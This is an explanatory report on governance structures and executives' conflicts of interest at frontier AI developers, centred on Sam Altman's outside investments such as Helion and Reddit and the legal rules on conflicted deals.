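# Conflicts of interest, governance changes and safety disclosure at frontier AI developers

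## Who runs the frontier AI companies, and what duties bind them?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok; and Meta, which owns Facebook. Several began by promising to put the public's interest above profit. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic wrote "the long-term benefit of humanity" into its charter.

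Frontier AI companies now need enormous sums of money. Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). People who invest on that scale expect a return, and those who spend the money may have personal financial interests. So it matters what else the companies' leaders own, who can appoint and dismiss them, and whether the companies make the safety disclosures they promised.

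Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under *Directors and Officers* in the Delaware Code, a company's board manages its business or directs those who do, so whoever elects the board ultimately controls nearly everything else. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. In early December 2026 the five developers stood as follows.

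| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who holds the most votes | Listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC (OpenAI Group) under a Delaware nonprofit (OpenAI Foundation) | The Foundation appoints every director | The Foundation, on the choice of directors | No |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | A trust without a financial stake elects four of seven directors; the co-founders' special share decides the other three | The seven co-founders jointly, 50.1% on general matters | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
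| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, Google's parent, an ordinary corporation | Alphabet's shareholders | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through supervoting shares | Yes, as Alphabet |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation | SpaceX's shareholders; one share class elects the majority | Elon Musk, about 85% | Yes, as SpaceX, since June 2026 |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Meta's shareholders | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, through supervoting shares | Yes |

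Supervoting shares carry several votes each, so founders can sell most of a company and still outvote the buyers. Google and Facebook both created such shares before they went public, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*. At SpaceX, each Class B share carries ten votes, and Class B holders also elect a majority of the directors. The preliminary May version of SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) left Musk's exact share of the votes blank. Mint and Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* both put it at 85%, and Mint reported that he held around 94% of the Class B shares.

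Anthropic's arrangement is odder, with two special shares described in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one share and uses it to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. Neither share carries any right to profits. Anthropic and SpaceX both count as "controlled companies" on Nasdaq because one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq excuses such companies from some of its governance rules, and SpaceX wrote that it intends to use the exemptions.

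OpenAI is not listed on any stock exchange. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reports that Altman, the chief executive, ruled out a listing that year and gave safety as the reason. The company's president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready to list in 2027, according to La Región's *La creadora de ChatGPT prevé salir a Bolsa en 2027* (2026). OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation held 26% of the company and Microsoft roughly 27% when the restructuring finished in October 2025, yet the Foundation appoints the whole board. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that the Foundation has the sole right to hire directors but only a non-exclusive right to fire them.

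### Conflicts of interest in everyday terms

If a block of flats needs a new roof and a member of its residents' committee owns half of a roofing firm bidding for the work, she has a conflict of interest. The conflict exists whether or not her stake in the firm sways her, because she helps decide for the other residents while having a private reason to favour one bid.

If she leaves the room and lets the others choose, she has recused herself, meaning she has stayed out of a decision because of a conflict. If the others still pick her firm, the contract is a related-party transaction, which is a deal between an organisation and either one of its own directors, officers or large owners or a firm in which such a person has an interest. Her firm may well have made the best offer. SpaceX made a related-party transaction in 2025 when it bought $131 million of Cybertrucks from Tesla, which Musk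 also runs. It paid the manufacturer's suggested retail price, according to Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX's IPO Filing*. That price is some reassurance about the terms, but it doesn't show whether SpaceX needed the trucks.

Directors and officers are fiduciaries, so their conflicts of interest are a legal matter. *Ask a MoFo*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide for company founders, defines a fiduciary as someone who must act for another person's benefit on all matters within the relationship. For example, an uncle who looks after a child's inheritance may not lend the money to himself on easy terms, even if he means to pay it back. Directors and officers owe a duty of loyalty, which bars them from using their position for private gain, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide.

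Having a conflict of interest is not misconduct, though hiding it or voting despite it may be. Successful businesspeople on any board will have other investments, so a rule against all conflicts would exclude most directors. Delaware law reflects this. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025) describes a "safe harbor" for deals in which a director or officer has an interest. If disinterested stockholders ratify such a deal, the law sharply limits later claims against those involved. The 2025 amendments also apply to some earlier deals. Delaware courts generally defer to the judgment of directors who have no material personal interest, according to Cooley GO, another law firm's guide. A conflict reduces that deference and makes a court more likely to examine how the board reached its decision.

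A director of any AI developer can have a conflict of interest without acting improperly. Donald Harrison, a Google executive, sits on SpaceX's board, while Google and SpaceX's AI arm build rival models. He therefore has a conflict whenever the board discusses AI. Whether he acts improperly depends on what he tells the other directors and which votes he joins.

### Three kinds of director

Directors of a charity, an ordinary company and a public benefit corporation (PBC) all owe duties of loyalty and care, but to different parties and for different purposes.

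Like any charity, OpenAI's nonprofit has no owners. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement under which California let OpenAI restructure, the nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit itself, its mission and the public it serves. They must act to further the mission and may pursue profit only as a means to it.

Directors of an ordinary company owe duties of loyalty and care "to the corporation and its stockholders", according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. They may spend money on safety if they believe it serves the company, such as by protecting its reputation, and courts will rarely second-guess them. Nothing obliges them to weigh harm to outsiders for its own sake. A shareholder tried to change that by suing Meta's directors in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2024). He argued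 that most investors are diversified, so directors who serve them must consider how a decision affects the whole economy and should not pursue profits that come from shifting costs onto others. By the court's account, his theory also meant that directors with most of their wealth in Meta stock would have a conflict with the company's diversified shareholders. The court found his authorities unpersuasive and kept directors' duties tied to the single firm. It added that founders who want directors to serve other ends can write those ends into the company's charter.

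*Public Benefit Corporations*, in the Delaware Code, requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The statute gives directors a great deal of discretion. A balancing decision satisfies their fiduciary duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest for a director. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to strike the balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith for the purposes of the rules on personal liability, so she is unlikely to pay damages.

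When a board must decide whether to release a profitable model after a worrying test result, its duties depend on the kind of organization it governs. A charity's directors must consider whether release serves the mission. Meta's directors must consider what is good for Meta, which may or may not lead them to wait. Anthropic's directors must weigh the interests of the public and investors, and could defend either decision so long as they studied the question and had no personal stake in it.

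Two state attorneys general negotiated a stricter rule for OpenAI. On safety and security issues, the directors of its PBC may consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns. At the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so they owed duties to both. OpenAI agreed to train such directors every year on the duties they owe to each.

### Who can go to court

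The state attorney general enforces a charity's duties, because the public that the charity serves is too diffuse to sue. The Delaware Department of Justice said in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that under state law it represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in California, even those formed in another state. The California statute also covers "public benefit corporations", which in California are a type of nonprofit, unlike Delaware's for-profit PBCs. OpenAI is the only one of the five companies controlled by a charity, so it is the only one where the attorneys general can enforce duties in this way.

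An ordinary company's shareholders can sue over a breach of duty, and in Delaware a tiny holding may be enough. A man with nine Tesla shares brought the case that cancelled Musk's 2018 pay package, although an appeal court restored it in late 2025. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, allows companies to bar suits by shareholders who together own less than 3% of the stock, and SpaceX has done so. At the $1.77 trillion valuation of its offering, 3% is about $53 billion. SpaceX also requires investors to take disputes to arbitration, which prevents them from bringing a class action.

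Under Delaware's PBC statute, only shareholders who own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares may sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. Customers, employees without stock and people harmed by a model cannot bring such a suit, and the statute explicitly provides that directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit.

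The listing rule makes a large difference to who can sue. Investors valued OpenAI at around $850 billion in March 2026, so a 2% stake would be worth about $17 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft could easily qualify on the stakes they held in October 2025, but few other shareholders could without joining together. Anthropic's flotation made it possible for ordinary funds to qualify. At the offer price of $83, a $2 million stake is about 24,100 shares, whereas 2% of the company would have cost some $22 billion. A plaintiff who meets the threshold still has the harder task of satisfying the other procedural rules for shareholder suits and showing that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or beyond the bounds of sound judgment.

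A plaintiff needs facts to support such a claim, but the public benefit corporation (PBC) statute requires little disclosure. A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but its board chooses the objectives and the standards of measurement. The company need not publish the report or have it verified by a third party unless its charter or bylaws require that. OpenAI went further and promised California a fully public report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. Newer AI disclosure laws add duties that do not depend on a company's legal form.

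### Why safety claims are hard to check

If a developer announces that it tested a model for help with building weapons and found the risk acceptable, an outsider who wanted to check this would need the version of the model that was tested, often without the public version's filters. They would also need the test questions and the full results, including runs the company chose not to report. To check a claim about how the model behaved in use, they would need the company's internal incident logs as well. The company holds all of this material, and the public normally gets the company's summary and a later version of the model.

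Officials who scrutinize an AI company may still depend on what the company tells them. Delaware's attorney general spent a year on OpenAI's restructuring and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. Yet California's agreement, which came out of the same process, records that the state's attorney general was "expressly and solely relying" on information and assurances from OpenAI, and it makes the state's position conditional on their accuracy. If OpenAI left out something material, the state has grounds to reopen the matter, but it must first discover the omission.

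### What each kind of evidence can show

Sources for claims about these companies differ in how much someone would risk by lying and how thoroughly others have checked the claims.

Sworn testimony and its exhibits are the strongest evidence. Lying under oath is a crime, and the other side's lawyers can question witnesses. Exhibits such as emails and contracts are often better than testimony because people wrote them before they knew there would be a lawsuit. But an honest witness can misremember, and lawyers pick the documents that help their case. A verdict may also turn on a narrow legal point without resolving the larger factual dispute.

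Securities filings are good evidence on ownership, voting rights and related-party deals, because people who bought a company's shares can sue it for misstating something important in a registration statement. Filings are weaker evidence on safety, because lawyers draft the risk warnings to protect the company, and a warning that something could happen is poor evidence that it has. The SEC also does not vouch for the contents. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its filing that the SEC had not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

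The value of an official inquiry depends on how investigators got their facts. Investigators who can compel documents and question witnesses may find what a company wants to keep private, while those who rely on what the company gives them can mostly establish what it claimed. An official decision not to object also doesn't amount to a finding that everything was in order.

A company's own statements are excellent evidence of what it promised and when, but much weaker evidence that it kept the promise, particularly where only the company has the data. They are more credible when they go against the company's interest, as when it reports its own failure.

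Named insiders (present or former employees, officers and directors who speak openly) can describe meetings and pressures that would not appear in any filing. They put their reputations at risk, and others can respond to them directly. But each saw only part of the organisation, and some have a grievance, work for a rival or own shares whose value depends on the story. An insider's first-hand observations deserve more weight than their guesses about a colleague's motives.

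Reports from unnamed sources are the hardest to assess, because readers cannot judge the sources' position or motives, and two outlets with the same story may have spoken to the same person. Still, a careful newsroom knows who its sources are and may have seen their documents, and such reports have often been the first sign of something that filings or testimony later confirmed.

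## What do OpenAI's leaders own outside the company, and where did it touch OpenAI's business?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his fortune by investing in other companies before and during his time at OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Some of those companies do business with OpenAI. Forbes estimates his fortune at $4 billion. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI and earned $66,000 from it in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026); NDTV Profit puts his salary at about $76,000. In 2023 he described his only interest in OpenAI as an "immaterial" one through Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, Fortune (2023) reported.

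By late 2023 Altman had personally invested in 125 companies, according to Gulf News, which cited the research firm PitchBook. Hydrazine, an investment firm he founded with his brothers, and other entities linked to him had backed two dozen more. He made over 20 investments in 2023 alone, while running OpenAI. Outsiders have struggled to value these investments. In March 2024 Massa and Galpotthawela (2024) reported a Bloomberg estimate of at least $2 billion for his whole fortune, while Quartz relayed a Wall Street Journal figure of at least $2.8 billion for his holdings.

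Boards of listed companies typically bar top executives from taking large stakes in outside ventures and pay them partly in shares, so that they gain when the company does. Altman, by contrast, gains when his outside companies do well, whether or not OpenAI does. The Journal drew this contrast in an April 2026 investigation, which Mint republished as *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*. Altman has also pledged startup shares as security for a credit line at JPMorgan and invests the borrowed money in more companies. A higher valuation for one of his startups may therefore benefit him long before he sells any shares.

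Altman now regrets turning down equity. At The New York Times' DealBook Summit later in 2026, Brockman recalled urging him to take shares when they set up the company's ownership, and Altman replied that he should have listened, NDTV Profit reported. Altman had earlier told Vanity Fair that declining was a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing". A chief executive who takes little pay and no shares invites distrust because people wonder what he gets instead, and most of Altman's wealth is in private companies that publish little about their owners.

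### Brockman's stake and his ties to Altman

Much of what the public knows about both men's finances came out in court in Oakland, California, in May 2026. Elon Musk, who provided most of OpenAI's early funding, had sued the company and its leaders, accusing them of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI, testified that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested no money of his own, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). That stake is about 3.5% of OpenAI at its valuation of $852 billion.

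Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, confronted Brockman with an entry Brockman had written in his private journal in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit. It read, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The entry is good evidence that he was thinking about his own wealth then, since he wrote it long before anyone sued, but it doesn't show that this wish determined any decision at OpenAI.

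Brockman's OpenAI shares create a different conflict from Altman's investments. Because he gains when OpenAI's business does well, his financial interest may conflict with the nonprofit's mission but seldom with the company's profits. However, he also has money in Altman's ventures. House Oversight Committee (2026) investigators, citing a Reuters report on the trial, wrote to Altman that Brockman holds stakes in two startups Altman backs and a percentage of Altman's family fund. Brockman also backs Helion, the fusion company that is Altman's largest known holding (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*). As Altman's deputy, Brockman would be an obvious person to take over a deal if Altman stepped aside, but he would have had a conflict in some of these deals too.

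### What the court document listed

On 12 May Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, with the value of Altman's holding in each at the end of 2025. The holdings totalled more than $2 billion, including about $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in the financial software company Stripe and $258 million in the anti-ageing company Retro Biosciences. The other six companies were the chip maker Cerebras, the social media company Reddit (whose shares Altman had sold by then), Lattice, Humane, Software Applications and Formation Bio.

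The list is very strong evidence of what Altman owned. The figures came from financial disclosures in the case, and Altman confirmed the Helion stake under cross-examination, according to GeekWire, which followed the hearing on the court's audio stream. The list is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing. Musk's side chose what to exhibit, and Musk runs a competing AI developer. The list shows that OpenAI dealt with each company, but a fast-growing business might well use Stripe whoever its chief executive was.

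The table covers the companies on which there is most to go on, including two that were not on Molo's list.

| Company | Altman's interest | OpenAI's dealings | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | About a third, $1.65 billion at the end of 2025 | Power agreements in 2024 and 2026; declined to invest | Court document and testimony; press reports on the proposed investment |
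| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million at the end of 2025 | Computing deal of $10 billion or more | Court document; press reports |
| Reddit (social media) | More than $600 million in 2024; sold by the end of 2025 | $200 million data deal in 2024 | Securities filings; testimony |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million at the end of 2025 | A partnership | Court document |
| Stoke Space (rockets) | Undisclosed, through the family office | Talks, no deal | Press reports from unnamed sources |
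| Merge Labs (brain-computer interfaces) | Board seat, no equity | Investment and joint research | OpenAI's announcement |

### Helion

Helion is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Nobody has shown that fusion can produce power commercially, and Helion has no revenue. Altman testified that he was friends with its founders and first invested in 2015, though the Journal reports that he became a shareholder in 2014. He became its chairman in 2015 and put in $375 million of a $500 million funding round in 2021.

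Altman brought Helion to OpenAI in late 2022. He testified that he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with the company and vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024 the two companies signed an agreement on future power supplies. Altman said that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. OpenAI had bought no power from Helion by the time of the trial, and he described the agreement as an opportunity to buy some in future.

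When Molo asked what the recusal had meant in practice, Altman answered that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That leaves out suggesting a partner and arguing for it, which happen before a board has anything to approve, and Altman had done both. He also acknowledged that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and he did that work while chairing a company that hoped to sell energy.

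According to the Journal, Altman then proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, which was behind schedule on a promised breakthrough and running low on cash. He formally had no part in the decision. According to Business Today's account of the Journal's report, staff who reviewed the idea doubted that Helion's technology would work, and some avoided an internal channel about the deal for fear that their messages would end up in court. The House Oversight Committee's letter repeats these details, but its footnotes lead back to the same Journal article, so the letter does not independently confirm them.

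#### What the proposal would have done to Altman's stake

Investors usually value a startup by multiplying the price of its newest share by the total number of shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares and the last buyer paid $1 for each, so it is valued at $100. Ann owns 30 shares, worth $30 on paper. A new investor then pays the company $13 for two newly issued shares, or $6.50 each. That $13 investment raises the valuation to $663 (102 shares at $6.50) and the paper value of Ann's shares to $195, a gain of $165.

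Investors valued Helion at $5.4 billion in January 2025, and Altman's $1.65 billion stake is about 31% of that. The Journal reported a planned round of up to $1 billion, half of it from OpenAI, at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times the earlier figure. If the $35 billion included the new money, existing shares would have been worth $34 billion, including about $10.4 billion for Altman's. OpenAI would have owned roughly 1.4% of Helion for its $500 million, while Altman's stake would have gained about $8.7 billion on paper.

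| Funding round | New money | Valuation | Altman's stake on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $425 million | $5.4 billion | $1.65 billion |
| Proposed, with OpenAI | About $1 billion | About $35 billion | About $10.4 billion |
| June 2026, without OpenAI | $465 million | $15.5 billion | About $4.6 billion |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are estimates. They assume that Altman neither bought nor sold shares and that Helion issued none except in the round itself. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese retelling of a June report in the Journal, puts the stake at $4.1 billion after the June round. Extra shares issued to employees or other investors could explain why that figure differs from the estimate.

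Altman could not have turned $10.4 billion of Helion shares into $10.4 billion of cash. There are few buyers for a third of an unproven fusion company, and the price would probably fall if he tried to sell. New investors in startups also often get better terms than earlier ones, such as the right to get their money back first, in which case the headline valuation overstates what the other shares are worth. But he would still have benefited from OpenAI giving Helion $500 million, because the money would have made Helion less likely to run short of cash and have to sell shares cheaply or close.

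The proposal also gave Altman conflicting interests in the price. OpenAI, as a buyer, should want to pay as little as possible for each Helion share, but a large existing shareholder like Altman usually wants new investors to pay more, because a higher price raises the value of his stake and dilutes it less.

#### What happened instead

OpenAI declined to invest but signed a separate agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, roughly the output of 25 Hoover Dams. This is probably the March 2026 agreement that came up at the trial, where Altman said he knew of it but wasn't familiar with its details. Helion later cited the contract in talks with prospective investors. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, as the companies explored working together on a larger scale, but he kept his shares and therefore his financial interest in Helion.

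Without OpenAI's money, Helion at first cut its target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. Mathur reported that in June it raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. That valuation was nearly three times Helion's valuation in January 2025, but less than half the one Altman had reportedly asked OpenAI to accept. The round is some evidence that other investors believed in Helion, but the Journal described Thrive as closely associated with Altman, and Helion could by then show investors a contract with OpenAI.

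The US government plans to invest a further $175 million in Sam Altman's fusion company through the Commerce Department, according to *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026). That would be the department's largest investment so far in any one fusion company.

Altman also asked SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting Helion deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. Recusal inside OpenAI could not have dealt with this conflict, because SoftBank had good reason to keep OpenAI's chief executive happy when he asked it to support a company in which he owned a large stake.

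### Cerebras and Reddit

Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025, a tiny amount next to OpenAI's computing contract with the company. Reuters puts the contract at $10 billion, while The Information's *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips* puts it at more than twice that, possibly because the deal had grown. According to Weinberg in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers*, OpenAI also earned a stake of roughly 3% in Cerebras by ordering chips and lending it money, and that stake could eventually be worth over $5 billion.

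Altman praised Cerebras's chips in a promotional video for its share offering in May 2026. His personal stake in the company gave him a reason to do so, but OpenAI had a much bigger one. 新智元 relays a claim that his stake had grown more than sixfold by June, which would make it worth around $20 million, a fraction of one percent of what OpenAI might gain. Altman told the court that he recused himself from key discussions with companies he had invested in, but neither Reuters nor GeekWire reports what he did about Cerebras. The stake could still be awkward if he hid it, but it is unlikely to explain why OpenAI committed to $10 billion of computing.

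Securities filings show that when Reddit listed its shares in 2024, Altman's stake had a first-day value of over $600 million. In May of that year, OpenAI agreed to a content partnership with Reddit, which GeekWire describes as a $200 million data deal. Altman took part in the negotiations, which Molo called an "obvious conflict". Altman replied that the board was to approve any final terms and that other people were in the room with him. He called the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

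Most people would not call this a recusal, since Altman took part in the negotiations and left only final approval to the board. That approval was still a safeguard, and the board may have had a sensible reason for involving him. He testified that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context.

The evidence is strongest for the Reddit deal, because both sides accept the main facts and Altman gave his account under oath. It does not show whether a negotiator with no Reddit shares would have paid less than $200 million for the data. Altman had sold his stake by the end of 2025, so the conflict no longer exists.

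### Rockets, longer lives and brain implants

In the summer of 2025, Altman approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker in Kent, Washington, and suggested that OpenAI buy the company or take a controlling stake. The pitch included building data centres in space. The talks stalled, according to Goel's *Did Altman eye a SpaceX rival?*, and people close to OpenAI later said they were no longer active. The Journal did not report until April 2026, months after news of the talks, that Altman's family had a stake in Stoke through Hydrazine, by then the family office. Mint reports that Altman is the shareholder, while Business Today reports that his husband invested.

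If OpenAI had bought Stoke outright, the family could have received money or OpenAI shares for its stake, a more direct benefit than a higher valuation on paper. The negotiations did not lead to a deal, and no published figure for the stake's size has emerged. Some people involved in the negotiations were surprised in February 2026 when Altman called the idea of data centres in space "ridiculous".

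Much less is known about Retro Biosciences, which is developing drugs against ageing. Altman's $258 million stake was one of the largest on the court's list. Reuters includes Retro among the companies with OpenAI deals, but doesn't give the terms or Altman's role. He has a clear conflict of interest whenever OpenAI deals with Retro, but it is impossible to judge whether he handled it well without knowing who proposed the partnership and who approved it.

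Altman helped set up Merge Labs, which works on brain-computer interfaces, as a rival to Musk's Neuralink. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was backing Merge and would work with it on AI. Altman sits on Merge's board but holds no equity, so he does not profit if its value rises. However, as a director of both companies, he owes loyalty to each, including when they negotiate with each other over price or technology.

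Altman once legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though it carried OpenAI's name. Clark's *OpenAI Dangles Perks and Early Access to Win Investments in AI Startups* reported that the $100 million fund, with money from Microsoft and other investors, had invested in at least 16 companies. Altman's legal ownership does not show that he made money from the fund, because its agreements determine who receives the profits on its investments. But it gave him, rather than OpenAI, legal control of a fund that could offer startups early access to OpenAI's technology. Altman has stakes in hundreds of startups, and some of those might have wanted the same access or competed with companies that got it.

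### How well Altman's defence stands up

Altman's defenders have a good case. He told OpenAI's board about Helion in 2022 and asked it to look into a deal, and someone trying to hide an interest would be unlikely to do that. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, called him "transparent" in court and said Altman had recused himself from the Helion discussions, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. Helion's spokesperson also said he had recused himself. OpenAI needs vast amounts of electricity and computing power, and Helion had agreements with Microsoft and the steelmaker Nucor in 2023, before it had one with OpenAI. When Altman proposed a $500 million investment, OpenAI turned him down. He also didn't take the OpenAI shares that Brockman urged on him, which he could have done if he had wanted to get rich from the company.

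The claim that the board knew is true of Helion, the fusion company Altman owns a large part of, but doubtful for the rest of his portfolio. The Journal reported that some of the directors who removed him in November 2023 felt they could not tell, without proper disclosures, how he might gain from deals he was making for OpenAI. That fits with Altman's testimony about 2022. Taylor joined the board after the removal, so his testimony is first-hand only for the period since then. He testified under oath, which counts for a lot, but as chair he was also defending his own board's supervision.

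The claim that Altman recused himself depends on a narrow meaning of "recused". He proposed the deal with Helion, which he part-owns, and withdrew only from the final decision. On Reddit, he took part in the negotiations. Courts may still defer to the disinterested directors who make the final decision, but the employees who prepare it work for the person with the conflict, and the unease over the Helion proposal suggests that some of them felt that conflict. Neither Reuters nor GeekWire names the executives who took over from Altman on these deals, which matters because Brockman has stakes of his own.

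OpenAI's refusal to invest $500 million is the best evidence that the safeguards worked. Staff raised doubts, and Altman took no formal part in the decision. Helion arguably still got something valuable in the power agreement. Whether that was a favour depends largely on what OpenAI gave for it. If the right to buy power costs little and OpenAI need not use it, a technology company might sensibly sign several such agreements. But 50 gigawatts is a hundred times the capacity of the plant Helion has agreed to develop for Nucor, and Helion has not finished building its first plant. Helion could use the contract to attract investors straight away, while OpenAI benefits only if fusion works.

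The argument that OpenAI needed these deals is strongest for Cerebras, which gave OpenAI computing power and a stake worth far more than Altman's. It also applies to Reddit if data counts as a need. It does little to explain a partnership on ageing or an investment in brain-computer interfaces. Neither addressed a shortage of power or chips, though both may have been good ideas for other reasons.

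Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI helps his case less than it seems to, because he loses nothing as a shareholder if OpenAI overpays one of his companies. It does suggest that he was not chiefly after money when he made the choice, and it has cost him a fortune if Brockman's stake is any guide. Giving him shares would hardly have removed the conflict. Suppose he had owned 3.5% of OpenAI, like Brockman, and OpenAI had invested $500 million in Helion and lost all of it. His share of the loss would have been about $18 million, against a paper gain of $8.7 billion when the deal went through. OpenAI therefore has to rely on full disclosure and on decisions by people with no stake in the outcome.

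OpenAI has published little that would let outsiders check what its leaders own outside the company or where those holdings overlapped with its business. The board that took over after Altman's removal introduced stricter conflict rules and an audit committee but did not publish the details. Rogelberg reported in *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO* that OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary paperwork with the SEC for a share offering in 2026. A public registration statement would have to describe significant related-party transactions.

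## Who checks executives' conflicts of interest, and what have the checks found?

OpenAI can lawfully buy from a company that its chief executive partly owns, and it may even get the best offer there. But people with nothing to gain have to make the decision, and they need to leave enough of a record for others to check it. For example, the residents' committee that needs a new roof, one of whose members owns half of a roofing firm, could proceed like this:

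1. Before anyone asks for quotes, she tells the others what she owns, what the contract would be worth to her and whether using the firm was her idea.
2. Members with no tie to her or the firm take over the decision. Her brother shouldn't be one of them, and nor should a neighbour who rents his flat from her.
3. She stays out of the whole matter. She doesn't draw up the shortlist, discuss the price with the firm or lobby her neighbours on the stairs.
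4. The others get rival quotes, and they accept her firm's only if a stranger's firm would have had to offer terms as good.
5. Somebody writes down, at the time, what she disclosed, who decided, what the other quotes were and why the committee chose as it did.

If she doesn't mention that the firm was her idea, the others may not think to look for alternatives. Without a written record, anyone who later doubts the choice has to rely on the memories of the people who made it.

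An executive with one outside holding can follow these steps whenever that company comes up. Altman had personally invested in 125 companies by late 2023, so OpenAI also needs an up-to-date register of his holdings that staff can check before talking to a new supplier.

### The rules behind the procedure

Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, which the state rewrote in March 2025, provides a "safe harbor" for conflicted deals. A director or officer cannot face damages or a court order because of the conflict if the deal meets any one of three tests. The first is that disinterested directors who know the material facts approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. The second is that disinterested shareholders approve it in an informed, uncoerced vote. The third is that the people involved show in court that the deal was fair to the company and its shareholders.

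On a board of seven with two conflicted directors, at least three of the other five must vote in favour. If four of the seven are conflicted, the board must use a committee of at least two disinterested directors.

The Delaware rule is laxer than the residents' procedure. Under the 2025 text, the approving directors must know what part the interested person played in starting, negotiating or approving the deal, but that person may still do all three. A chief executive could propose a deal with his own fusion company, or help negotiate with a website he part-owns, and remain within the safe harbour if the other directors knew of his role. OpenAI's commercial arm was a limited liability company until October 2025, and the owners of such companies can largely set their own rules on duties. Section 144 therefore matters more for OpenAI's future deals than for its 2024 deals with Helion and Reddit.

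Federal tax law also applies, because OpenAI's parent is a charity. Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code prohibits a charity from using its earnings to enrich insiders. If the charity gives an insider more than it gets back, directly or through an entity it controls, section 4958 taxes the insider 25% of the excess. The insider must also repay the excess, and failing to do so adds a tax of 200% of it. Managers who knowingly approve such a deal owe 10% of the excess, up to a total of $20,000 per deal.

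If OpenAI had bought $500 million of Helion shares at the proposed valuation of $35 billion, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had later valued the company at $15.5 billion, the figure outside investors accepted in June 2026, the shares would have been worth about $221 million. OpenAI would have overpaid by about $279 million, and the initial tax would have been about $70 million. Helion would owe that tax only if it counted as an insider, which a company does if a charity's insiders and their relatives together hold more than 35% of the company's votes. Altman's stake was about 31% by value, but Brockman has also invested in Helion, and the IRS would probably add his votes to Altman's.

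The IRS presumes that a price was fair if people without a conflict approved it in advance, relied on data about comparable deals and recorded their reasons at the time. It can rebut that presumption with its own evidence.

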